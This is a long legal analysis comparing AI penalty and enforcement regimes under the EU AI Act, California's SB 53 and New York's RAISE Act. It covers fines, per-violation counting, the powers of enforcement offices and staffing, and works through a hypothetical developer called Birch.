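The wording of the daily limit is clumsy. In the clean text of *Article 75c Non-compliance, Fines and Periodic Penalty Payments*, it is 5 percent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year per day". Read literally, the second half would allow the Commission to take 5 percent of a year's sales every day, or €2 billion a day from Birch, and use up a full year's sales in 20 days. The sensible reading is 5 percent of average daily turnover:

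daily cap = 0.05 × T / 365

For Birch, the payments come to about €5.5 million a day, or €164 million after 30 days. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, they reach 3 percent of annual turnover, the maximum fine for most breaches, after 219 days. They come on top of any fine, and the company can stop them at any time by complying.

These powers applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission was consulting on draft rules for the detailed procedure until 9 November and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Article 75c covers fewer breaches for now because the postponed duties for high-risk systems have not started. An ordinary chatbot therefore mainly has to avoid the prohibited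 practices and meet transparency rules, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

### Two penalties for one event

Many breaches fall under only one of the two articles. If Birch's chatbot does not tell people that they are talking to an AI, only Article 75c applies. If Birch never tested the model for dangerous capabilities, only Article 101 applies, even if the chatbot has worked perfectly.

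Other events involve both the system and the model. Suppose Birch's chatbot manipulates thousands of users into harming themselves. That could be a prohibited practice by the system. It could also show that Birch breached its duties for a systemic-risk model by failing to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale manipulation by the model. The two caps together come to 10 percent of turnover, or €4 billion.

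EU law forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. Two charges count as the same offence if they rest on the same facts, even if the charges have different names. But in its 2022 *bpost* judgment the Court of Justice allowed two penalties for the same facts only if clear rules make the overlap predictable, the proceedings are coordinated and close together in time, and the total fits the seriousness of the offence.

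The Commission would therefore do best to base the two fines on different conduct. Birch's decision to skip a test of the model in March is separate from its failure to filter the chatbot's answers in June, even though both contributed to the same harm. If the whole case rests on one missing filter, a second fine looks much harder to defend, particularly since the Commission would be imposing both fines under the same law.

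The Omnibus addresses a related overlap in its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles. When a chatbot is part of a very large platform, the DSA may also apply, and DSA enforcers and the AI Office should each take account of final fines on the same provider for the same conduct. No comparable text directly addresses the overlap between Articles 75c and 101. Birch would have to rely on the general ban on double punishment and the requirement that every fine be proportionate.

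### Daily payments for model providers

Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but the same paragraph empowers it to impose only fines. The article sets no daily limit or start date for periodic penalty payments, and it doesn't list the orders they could enforce.

The phrase on daily payments looks like a leftover from drafting, though a supporter of such payments could argue that it must mean something. The European Commission's official text of the paragraph has other slips, including a missing verb in the sentence on codes of practice. The procedural regulation also mentions daily payments in its rules on time limits, but this is weak support. The regulation's stated subject is decisions under Article 101, and the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself a new power to punish. The Court's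 power to change the amount also extends only to fines.

The Commission probably cannot impose daily payments on a model provider. The DSA and Article 75c both create that power expressly, with a ceiling and a list of uses, but the legislature did not add it to Article 101 when it wrote Article 75c in 2026.

The Commission can instead fine the provider again. If Birch refuses access to a model, the Commission can fine it up to €1.2 billion. If Birch still refuses, the Commission can make a new request and treat another refusal as a new breach. But each fine requires its own preliminary findings, at least 21 days for the provider to reply, and a decision. Birch would owe nothing extra in the meantime. Refusing an inspection of its chatbot, by contrast, could cost it €5.5 million a day.

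## The per-violation penalties of California and New York

In California and New York, the maximum penalty rises with the number of violations, whereas under Article 101 of the EU AI Act it rises with the company's turnover. Neither state's law defines a single violation, so two months of misconduct could cost a developer $1 million or, in theory, more than $100 million, depending on how a court counts violations.

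### California's four breaches

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty section of SB 53, subjects a large frontier developer to "a civil penalty in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation". The cap is $1 million per violation. Four kinds of breach qualify:

| Breach | Example |
|---|---|
| Failing to publish or transmit a compliant document | The developer releases a model without a transparency report |
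| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework | The developer announces that it ran a safety test that it had in fact skipped |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | The developer reports on day 20 instead of day 15 |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | The developer drops a review that its framework promises |

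The word "compliant" broadens the first breach, so a developer that publishes a framework but leaves out how it protects its model weights has probably still broken the law.

Unlike Article 101, California's section does not require intent or negligence, so an honest mistake can lead to a penalty unless it is a false statement made reasonably and in good faith. The section also doesn't define severity, so a court would presumably look at what the developer knew and how much danger it created.

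SB 53 does not penalise harm itself. If a model helps someone build a weapon, its developer owes no penalty under SB 53 as long as it followed its framework, told the truth and reported the incident on time. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have penalised developers whose models caused death, injury or property damage. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, those maximums would be $50 million and $150 million.

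SB 53's list of breaches also omits some of its smaller duties. A developer must review its framework every year and keep unredacted copies of its documents for five years, but neither duty involves publishing or transmitting anything. The omission matters little for the annual review, because the framework must describe how the developer will revisit it, and skipping the review would probably violate the framework. No similar requirement backs up the duty to keep copies.

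The penalty section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers them. During the debate, trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to this focus on size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small developer can build an influential and possibly risky model.

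### New York's two sets of penalties

New York's penalties are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), better known as S8828, which became chapter 96 of the year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It covers the same four breaches by the same class of company. The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again depending on severity. For n violations:

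New York maximum = $1 million + (n − 1) × $3 million

Four violations could therefore cost $10 million in New York and $4 million in California.

The Act does not define a "subsequent" violation. The state could argue that it means any violation after the first, even if the attorney general brings them all in one lawsuit. A developer would argue that the higher cap is meant for repeat offenders and applies only once a court has found a first violation. Four violations in a first case would then cost at most $4 million, as in California. The wording better supports the state's reading, because the Act refers to violations and does not mention earlier judgments.

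The DFS penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement is much smaller, at $1,000 a day. A developer would owe $1 million only after 1,000 days, or nearly three years, without filing.

The attorney general may be able to reach that sum sooner. The larger penalty covers any document that the developer must publish or transmit "under this article", which seems to include a disclosure statement. The daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty", so the Act appears to allow both. The developer could reply that the legislature set a specific penalty for this breach, and that courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one.

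### How the caps fell

SB 53 originally left the size of the penalty blank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), contains amendments that filled the blank with three tiers. The tiers depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. On 5 September 2025 the legislature replaced the tiers with one cap.

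| Violation | Cap in July 2025 | Final cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without a material risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The cap fell from $10 million to $1 million only in the last row, though the committee's September analysis describes the whole change that way. For an accidentally late report, the cap rose a hundredfold, and the developer lost its 30 days to correct the violation. A court would still probably order far less than $1 million for a late report, because the amount depends on severity.

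The September amendments also removed independent audits, which were due to start in 2030. An auditor would have checked every year whether each large developer had substantially complied with its own safety document. These audits would have provided good evidence of the fourth kind of breach, which outsiders can rarely see.

The September analysis describes the amendments as a whole as a response to opponents' concerns and gives no separate reason for the new cap. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected to the cap. They called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They also wanted the attorney general to concentrate on material failures. They had a point about paperwork, since the July draft had treated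 it far more leniently.

Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that developers should be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. It also argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is mainly an argument for putting the same duty on every developer, and it holds with a small penalty only if developers would rather not break the law at all.

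The final cap is harder to reconcile with what Newsom wrote when he vetoed SB 1047, that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". A year later he signed a bill whose penalties the committee called "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the vote in the full Assembly, cites an estimate that enforcing the law would cost at least "the low hundreds of thousands of dollars" if the attorney general's department hires staff to do it. One maximum penalty could cover that cost, but a $50,000 penalty for a late document could not.

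New York's caps fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million when negotiators replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The earlier version also had a $10,000 penalty for each violation of its whistleblower provisions, according to the California committee's September analysis. The amended text has no whistleblower section, so it dropped that penalty.

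The amended Act's findings cover transparency and incident reporting but not the size of the penalties. The simplest explanation for the cut is that New York wanted to match California, since both states now have the same cap for a first violation. New York kept the threefold increase for repeat violations.

### Sixty days and three models

Birch, the hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion, promises in its framework to review each of its frontier models every week for signs that users are getting help with weapons. In February 2027 it stops reviewing three of the models for 60 days and misses eight reviews of each.

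| What counts as one violation | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each missed review | 24 | $24 million | $70 million |
| Each day | 60 | $60 million | $178 million |
| Each model on each day | 180 | $180 million | $538 million |

The New York figures assume that Birch has no earlier violations and that every violation after the first counts as subsequent.

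Birch would argue that it committed one violation. Both laws penalise a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and Birch has one framework for all its models and made one decision to stop the reviews. On this reading, the length of the lapse and the number of models would affect how severe the violation was, but could not raise the penalty above $1 million.

The attorney general could answer that Birch made a separate promise about each model. If the whole episode counted as one violation, a developer that had already stopped reviewing one model could stop reviewing the others without raising its maximum penalty. This argument seems reasonable when the promise concerns individual models, but it would be weaker if Birch had broken a company-wide promise, such as keeping a safety committee.

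A daily count looks unlikely, especially in New York. The legislature there wrote "for each day" into the DFS penalty but left those words out of the attorney general's penalty one section earlier. California's legislature has also written daily penalties into other laws, including the Water Code.

Counting each missed review as a violation follows the wording of Birch's promise most closely, but it would reward vague drafting. A developer that promised to review every model weekly could commit 24 violations in two months, while one that promised to review models "regularly" might commit one, or none that the state could prove.

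The most likely result is one violation or three, for a maximum of $1 million or $3 million in California and $1 million or $7 million in New York. The state could raise the total more safely by adding other kinds of breach. If Birch falsely stated in three transparency reports that the reviews were continuing, that would probably add three violations to the three for the models. The maximum for all six would be $6 million in California and $16 million in New York.

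### How a California court counted 241,630 violations

California's courts have already applied older laws that set a penalty per violation without defining a violation. In *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in April 2022, the attorney general had sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon under the state's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. Each law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

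The trial court counted each misleading instruction leaflet and each marketing communication as a violation. It found 153,351 violations of the first law and 121,844 of the second, according to Justia's case summary, *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. At $1,250 per violation, the penalty came to nearly $344 million.

Ethicon wanted the court to count days instead, or to use the rate at which patients needed another operation. The misconduct had lasted 17 years, or about 6,200 days, so a daily count would have limited the penalty to about $31 million, even at the full $2,500 under both laws. Under SB 53 the two sides would probably swap positions, because counting days would greatly increase the penalty for most breaches.

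The Court of Appeal accepted the count by communication. It explained that courts decide what a violation is case by case, and it relied on earlier advertising cases:

- In *Olson* (1979), a case about misleading newspaper advertisements, the court refused to count every copy sold. One advertisement in the *Los Angeles Times* could have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law. The court counted at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it.
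- In *Morse* (1993), a lawyer had posted misleading offers to homeowners. The court counted every letter, because he had aimed each one at a particular person and designed it to be read.

The court in *Olson* also said the number of violations should be reasonably related to what the defendant gained or could have gained. Ethicon had aimed its leaflets and brochures at doctors and likely patients, so the Court of Appeal thought they were more like the lawyer's letters than a newspaper advertisement. Business groups had argued in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* that violations should depend on the consumers a company advertised to, not on the number of communications.

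The court removed 33,565 violations for sales conversations and events, and nearly $42 million in penalties for them, because the state had not proved what Ethicon's representatives said there. That left 241,630 violations and a penalty of about $302 million. NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* reported that the penalty became final in February 2023, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

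An attorney general who wanted to count three models would likewise need evidence that Birch had stopped the reviews of all three. But the court accepted an estimate of how many brochures Ethicon had distributed, partly because Ethicon could not provide an exact number, so poor records might not protect Birch either.

### Why SB 53 may be different

The biggest difference is the size of the cap. A maximum of $2,500 per violation means little to a large company unless there are thousands of violations. SB 53's cap is 400 times higher, so a single violation can bring a substantial penalty. If the court in the Ethicon case had found the same number of violations with a $1 million cap, the maximum would have been about $242 billion. A court would surely reject that figure as unconstitutional, as the court in *Olson* did with a much smaller one.

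The conduct is different too. Ethicon sent hundreds of thousands of separate communications, each a chance to sell a product. A developer that skips a safety review sends no communications, and though it may save money or release a model sooner, that gain doesn't divide naturally into units. The closest parallel is SB 53's ban on false statements, but a statement posted once on a public website looks more like a newspaper advertisement than a letter.

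The older laws also give judges factors to consider, including how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant is worth. The trial court in the Ethicon case noted that Johnson & Johnson had a net worth of more than $70 billion. SB 53 mentions only the severity of the violation, so Birch could argue that its wealth is irrelevant to the amount. The state would reply that a penalty too small for Birch to notice cannot deter it, but that argument is hard to base on the word "severity".

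Birch could also quote the legislative committee's September analysis, which states that liability under SB 53 "is capped to a maximum of one million dollars". The wording is loose, because the bill set the cap per violation, and a court would follow the statute. Still, it suggests that legislators did not expect penalties of $60 million or $180 million.

Parts of the Ethicon decision would help the state. The court held that a stated maximum per violation gave the company fair notice of what it might owe, even though the total was probably the largest ever upheld in a reported decision under those laws. In considering whether the fine was unconstitutionally excessive, the court looked at how culpable the company was, how the penalty compared with the harm, what similar laws allowed, and whether the company could pay. Birch would struggle to argue that it could not pay $3 million. A developer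 whose breach had caused no harm would have a better case against a much larger total.

### California's older laws as a second route

For some false statements, the laws used against Ethicon could expose an AI company to larger penalties than SB 53. Suppose Birch stops reviewing its models every week but emails 100,000 business customers in California to say that it still does. SB 53 would probably allow a penalty of $1 million for the false statement. If a court counted each email as a violation, as the court did with Ethicon's brochures, and again chose $1,250 per violation, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law alone would be $125 million.

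The state would have to show that the emails were likely to deceive customers, and a judge could choose a much lower amount per email. But SB 53's penalty section does not rule out this kind of case. It reserves only its own penalty for the attorney general. The Unfair Competition Law's penalties can generally be added to those in other laws, and local prosecutors can seek them too.

That law also covers "unlawful" business practices, which might let the state penalize the smaller developers that SB 53's penalty section leaves out. Most penalties would be very small. A start-up that failed to publish one transparency report might be charged with a single violation, for which the maximum penalty is $2,500.

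### Private lawsuits

Private parties cannot collect the main penalties in either state. A customer who learns that Birch has stopped its reviews can report this to the attorney general, but the RAISE Act gives the customer no right to sue.

People can still sue under other laws. New York's Act preserves existing rights and remedies, so someone injured by a model could bring an ordinary negligence claim. The developer's framework might be useful evidence because it records the precautions the company considered necessary. The Act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, such as a user who misused the model.

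California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. They can sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees if they win. The final law dropped the July draft's protection for contractors.

A customer could also try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but would have to show a loss of money or property. A customer who won could get only a refund or a court order, because civil penalties under that law go to public authorities.

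### Penalties in both states for the same conduct

California and New York can both penalise a developer for the same conduct. Neither law requires one state to wait for the other or to subtract what the other has collected. The US Constitution's ban on double jeopardy would not prevent this, because it applies to criminal punishment and treats each state as a separate authority. EU law places stricter limits on penalising the same facts twice.

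New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This will rarely exclude a large developer, since an online chatbot available to New Yorkers almost certainly qualifies. If courts in both states counted Birch's 60-day lapse by model, the maximum penalties would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, or $10 million combined. If the lapse had ended before 2027, only California could seek a penalty.

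Some conduct violates only one state's law. A developer that reports a critical safety incident ten days after discovering it meets California's 15-day deadline but misses New York's 72-hour deadline. It could owe New York up to $1 million for a first violation.

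## The offices that enforce the rules and what they can order

In the EU, one institution investigates developers, orders changes and imposes fines. California and New York each divide the work between an office that receives reports and an elected attorney general who has to sue to obtain penalties. The EU can also order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. Neither state's frontier AI law gives anyone that power.

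| Power under the frontier AI law | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DFS office |
| Demand access to a model | Commission | Nobody | Nobody |
| Order a model off the market | Commission | Nobody | Nobody |
| Make further rules | Commission | Office of Emergency Services, on one narrow point | DFS office |
| Impose or seek the main penalty | Commission, by its own decision | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court |

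### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office's staff investigate, but the Commission, whose members are politicians, decides on fines. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. But commissioners have other goals, such as trade with the United States and the growth of Europe's AI industry, and nothing in the AI Act stops those goals from influencing a decision on a fine. National data protection authorities are more insulated from politics because EU law requires them to be completely independent.

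A single enforcer also has advantages. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that dividing the enforcement of EU data protection law among 27 national authorities has slowed it. Some have also drawn criticism for thin staffing and inconsistent decisions. A model developer faces the same authority wherever in the EU it sets up its office, so it gains nothing by looking for a lenient country.

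### From the first request to the court

The Commission can investigate a model and order changes to it without opening proceedings for a fine. Suppose the AI Office hears that the newest model from Birch, the hypothetical company with a turnover of €40 billion, gives expert help with cyberattacks despite Birch's safeguards.

The AI Office would normally begin with a request for information. It could ask for Birch's test results and technical documentation, and would have to state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. The Commission has few other ways to learn how Birch trained and tested the model, so it would rely heavily on Birch's answer. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised more trust to companies that signed the code of practice and told the others to expect more requests, and more detailed ones. When he wrote in May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that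 had not signed.

If the documents leave doubts, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can also do so after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Before asking for access to the model, the Commission may invite Birch to a structured dialogue about the company's own tests and safeguards.

Under its procedural regulation, the European Commission can issue a decision specifying what Birch must open up, by what technical means and by when. Access can cover the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, up to everything that Birch's own employees can reach. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the tests. It can make Birch switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, because Birch could otherwise study the test questions and adjust the model to pass them.

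The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can find them through an open call, a standing list or a tender, or choose members of the scientific panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Birch can object to an expert on these grounds. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission treated such contracts strictly, it would exclude evaluators who gained their experience by testing models for developers.

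If the evaluation finds a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can hold another structured dialogue. Birch might offer to block certain requests and retest the model monthly. The Commission can make such commitments binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which a company can promise to change its conduct and avoid a formal finding that it broke the law. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want confrontation. If Birch offers nothing useful, the Commission can request specific measures, up to the withdrawal of the model.

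Before it can fine Birch, the Commission has to open proceedings and send preliminary findings, which set out the breach it believes it can prove. Birch then has at least 21 days to reply. It can ask for more time before the deadline passes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Fifty pages is enough for a legal argument, but 21 days is short for a dispute about how a model behaves, because Birch may need to repeat the Commission's tests.

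Birch can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential information blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom Birch has named in advance can read the unredacted file, and they cannot pass on what they read. A Birch engineer who could explain an odd test result may therefore never see all the data behind it. The Commission can also withhold its own internal documents and those of the scientific panel. Companies often dispute access to the file in competition cases, and Birch would probably raise it in any appeal.

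The case ends with a fine or with a decision to close it. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on Birch's model, the Commission must let that company comment before closing it. The Commission can reopen a closed case if Birch breaks its commitments, if the information behind the closing decision was wrong, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Birch can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice.

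The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case, apart from the limitation periods. The DSA is again the best guide to the likely pace. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the DSA's main duties taking effect in August 2023. It imposed the fine in December 2025, about two years later.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers, and a withdrawal would end its supply in the EU. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can do either quickly by blocking European customers. A recall can achieve much less if the provider has published the weights, because it cannot delete copies that others have downloaded.

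Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal is more drastic, but oddly it only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence, since EU law requires every order to be proportionate. The provider normally has at least 10 working days to comment before the Commission acts, under a rule borrowed from EU product law.

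A provider that ignores a measure the Commission requests risks a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, which may be too little to make it withdraw a model. If a fifth of Birch's turnover came from European customers of the model, withdrawing it would cost about €8 billion a year in sales, or €22 million a day. The maximum fine of €1.2 billion equals about 55 days of those sales. The Commission probably cannot add daily payments to force a model provider to comply, so Birch could take in more money by continuing to sell the model and paying the fine, at least until the Commission fined it again. Only an unusually reckless company would do this, though, and many business customers would not want to depend on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market.

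Birch could also challenge the order in court, but this would not automatically suspend it. To get a suspension, Birch would have to persuade a judge that it had an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The EU courts rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable. A withdrawal could therefore hurt a developer long before any fine became final.

### Interim measures

In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures under its procedural regulation without waiting for a full investigation. It must make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before the company has made its full defence. There must also be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The measures can include preventing a model from reaching the market.

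This lets the Commission stop a release, even though the Act has no licensing scheme. If the AI Office learned a week before launch that Birch had skipped the required evaluations of a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the Commission could order Birch to withhold the model, and a long delay could cost Birch far more than a fine.

The legal basis for interim orders is weaker than the regulation's wording suggests. The regulation rests on two provisions of the AI Act, one on evaluating models and one on proceedings for fines. An order to keep a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a proceeding for a fine, so Birch could object, as with daily payments, that a procedural regulation cannot create a new power. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order only does the same thing faster. The Commission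 also needs that argument because Article 101 has no separate fine for disobeying an interim order, so it could fine Birch for disobedience only if the order counted as a measure under Article 93.

Oddly, the AI regulation, read literally, allows interim measures only "before opening proceedings", while the DSA allows them during proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance. Unlike the DSA, the AI regulation also doesn't require an interim order to have a fixed duration, though a court would be unlikely to let a temporary order run for years on preliminary evidence. The Commission could avoid an argument over the wording by issuing the order before it opens proceedings.

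### Whether the AI Office has enough people

When the Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it announced that the office would employ more than 140 people, including technical staff, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Only some of the staff supervise model providers, and the office also promotes AI research and innovation.

Christoph writes that the AI Office is significantly under-resourced. He says the unit that oversees systemic-risk models is small, and that even fewer independent evaluators can assess the most capable models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The officials who enforce the DSA had more staff and experience from years of competition cases. The Digital Omnibus has since made the AI Office responsible for supervising many chatbots and other AI systems as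 well.

A small team could still be effective because it only has to watch the few most advanced developers, and the code of practice gives signatories a standard way to document what they have done. A handful of lawyers can establish that a summary of training data is missing, and outside experts can do some of the testing.

The harder cases need staff who can judge whether a developer's tests were good enough, and who can keep up when several companies release models within weeks of each other. Access to a model's weights is little use to an authority without the staff and computing power to examine them. The AI Office probably has enough staff to enforce the paperwork requirements, but Christoph's account gives little reason to think it could run several serious model evaluations at once.

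### California's Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Under SB 53 it also receives developers' incident reports and their confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. The office is part of the governor's administration, but voters elect the attorney general separately, so the governor cannot simply order the attorney general to sue or not sue a developer.

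The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave the incident reports to the attorney general. The September 2025 amendments sent them to the Office of Emergency Services instead, according to *Artificial intelligence models*, a California Legislature analysis of the final bill. The office knows how to respond to emergencies, but it doesn't usually investigate companies, and SB 53 gives it few tools to do so.

According to AGORA's copy of the law, an incident report has to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The agency must review each report from a developer, but the law does not expressly allow it to demand further documents, question staff or test the model, and the agency cannot impose penalties.

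The agency may forward incident reports to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not require it to tell the attorney general about a suspected violation. The forwarding clause does not cover the summaries of internal risks, and another clause restricts those summaries to people with a specific need to know. The attorney general could argue that an investigation creates such a need. Still, if a developer broke a promise in its framework and described the result in a confidential summary, the attorney general might never contact the developer, because the agency had not shared the summary.

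The agency's only express power to make rules under SB 53 concerns incident reporting. If a federal reporting standard is at least as strict as California's, the agency can allow developers to follow it instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53. New York's law contains the same option.

### California's attorney general and court orders

The attorney general has better ways to investigate. Employees whom SB 53 protects from retaliation can report violations directly to the attorney general and use an existing state whistleblower hotline. California's Government Code allows the attorney general to issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit. Once a case begins, the court can order the developer to hand over internal messages and test results. The state may need all these tools to prove that a company broke its own framework.

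The penalty section of SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, not for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). A different part of the law allows an employee to ask a court for a temporary injunction against retaliation.

Other California laws explicitly authorise injunctions. The state's privacy law, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, makes a business that violates it "subject to an injunction" as well as a civil penalty. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1385.0033* uses similar wording and adds that the attorney general is entitled to injunctions and other remedies that the court considers appropriate. A developer could argue that legislators know how to authorise an injunction and chose not to in SB 53.

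The attorney general could probably get one anyway through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. SB 53 states that it does not limit remedies under existing law, so it would be hard to argue that the civil penalty is the only remedy. If Birch published a framework without the required section on cybersecurity, a court could order it to publish a complete one.

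It is less clear whether a court could keep a model off the market. SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, so the attorney general could not sue over the danger alone. But a judge could order Birch not to release a model without its transparency report, and Birch could end that delay by publishing the report.

A specific promise in the framework could lead to a much stronger order. If Birch had written that it would never release a model with certain biological capabilities until it had installed a particular safeguard, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that promise. The court would have little to enforce if Birch had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards". California's nearest equivalent to the Commission's power of withdrawal therefore depends largely on what the company chose to write in its framework.

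### Staff for California's enforcement

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis for a hearing on 20 August 2025, gives the most detailed estimate of what enforcement would need. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to need outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, at a cost of about $2 million a year. The department said it could not absorb the cost and would need extra money to carry out the law.

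That estimate is too high for the current law because it covered the July draft, under which the attorney general would also have received the incident reports and the auditors' summaries. The later estimate for the final bill started in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That would probably pay for one or two people, who could do little more than check the published documents and prepare a simple case.

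Eight posts would be a tiny share of the department, which had a proposed budget of $1.3 billion and 6,185 positions for 2025–26 (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2025). The attorney general could move lawyers from other work if a major case came up. The department has already fought a rich company for years and won, in its pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson.

Technical knowledge is harder to borrow from elsewhere in the department. In 2025 the department estimated that building its own AI expertise under a separate bill, SB 69, would take 28 staff and $7 million a year, including consultants to advise and train them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For SB 53, it had estimated eight staff and a yearly cost also three and a half times smaller. The SB 69 estimate covers wider work, but it suggests that the department did not think eight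 people would give it real expertise in AI.

### New York's DFS office

New York gave its reporting system to DFS, which supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience is closer to the work the RAISE Act requires than a disaster agency's experience is, but checking a bank's security is still very different from judging whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Alston & Bird, another law firm, describes the Act as a significant expansion of DFS's authority, which now covers large AI developers outside finance.

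DFS named the new office DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Spangler reported on 21 September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), that its first full-time employee would be the deputy director, Marc Gilman. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The office had opened registration for large frontier developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

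The governor appoints the superintendent who runs DFS, with the state senate's consent. On 3 December 2026, Kaitlin Asrow was still acting superintendent. Faridi (2026), in *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight*, reports that she asked banks, financial technology companies and AI developers that day how they supervise AI agents that carry out tasks for customers. The request concerns financial services, not the RAISE Act, but DFS could learn something from the answers about how developers control their models.

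The office's main advantage over California's is its power to make rules. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, authorises the office to adopt any rules it needs to implement the Act. The office may also consider new reporting or publication duties that would improve safety and transparency, such as reporting what happened after an incident or sending safety frameworks directly to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable power.

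These rules could expand what the attorney general can penalise, because the main penalty covers any document required "under this article". If the office required a detailed report 30 days after every critical safety incident, a developer that didn't send one could probably face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The office could not raise that cap. It would also struggle to justify a rule banning the release of risky models, because its power to add duties covers reporting and publication.

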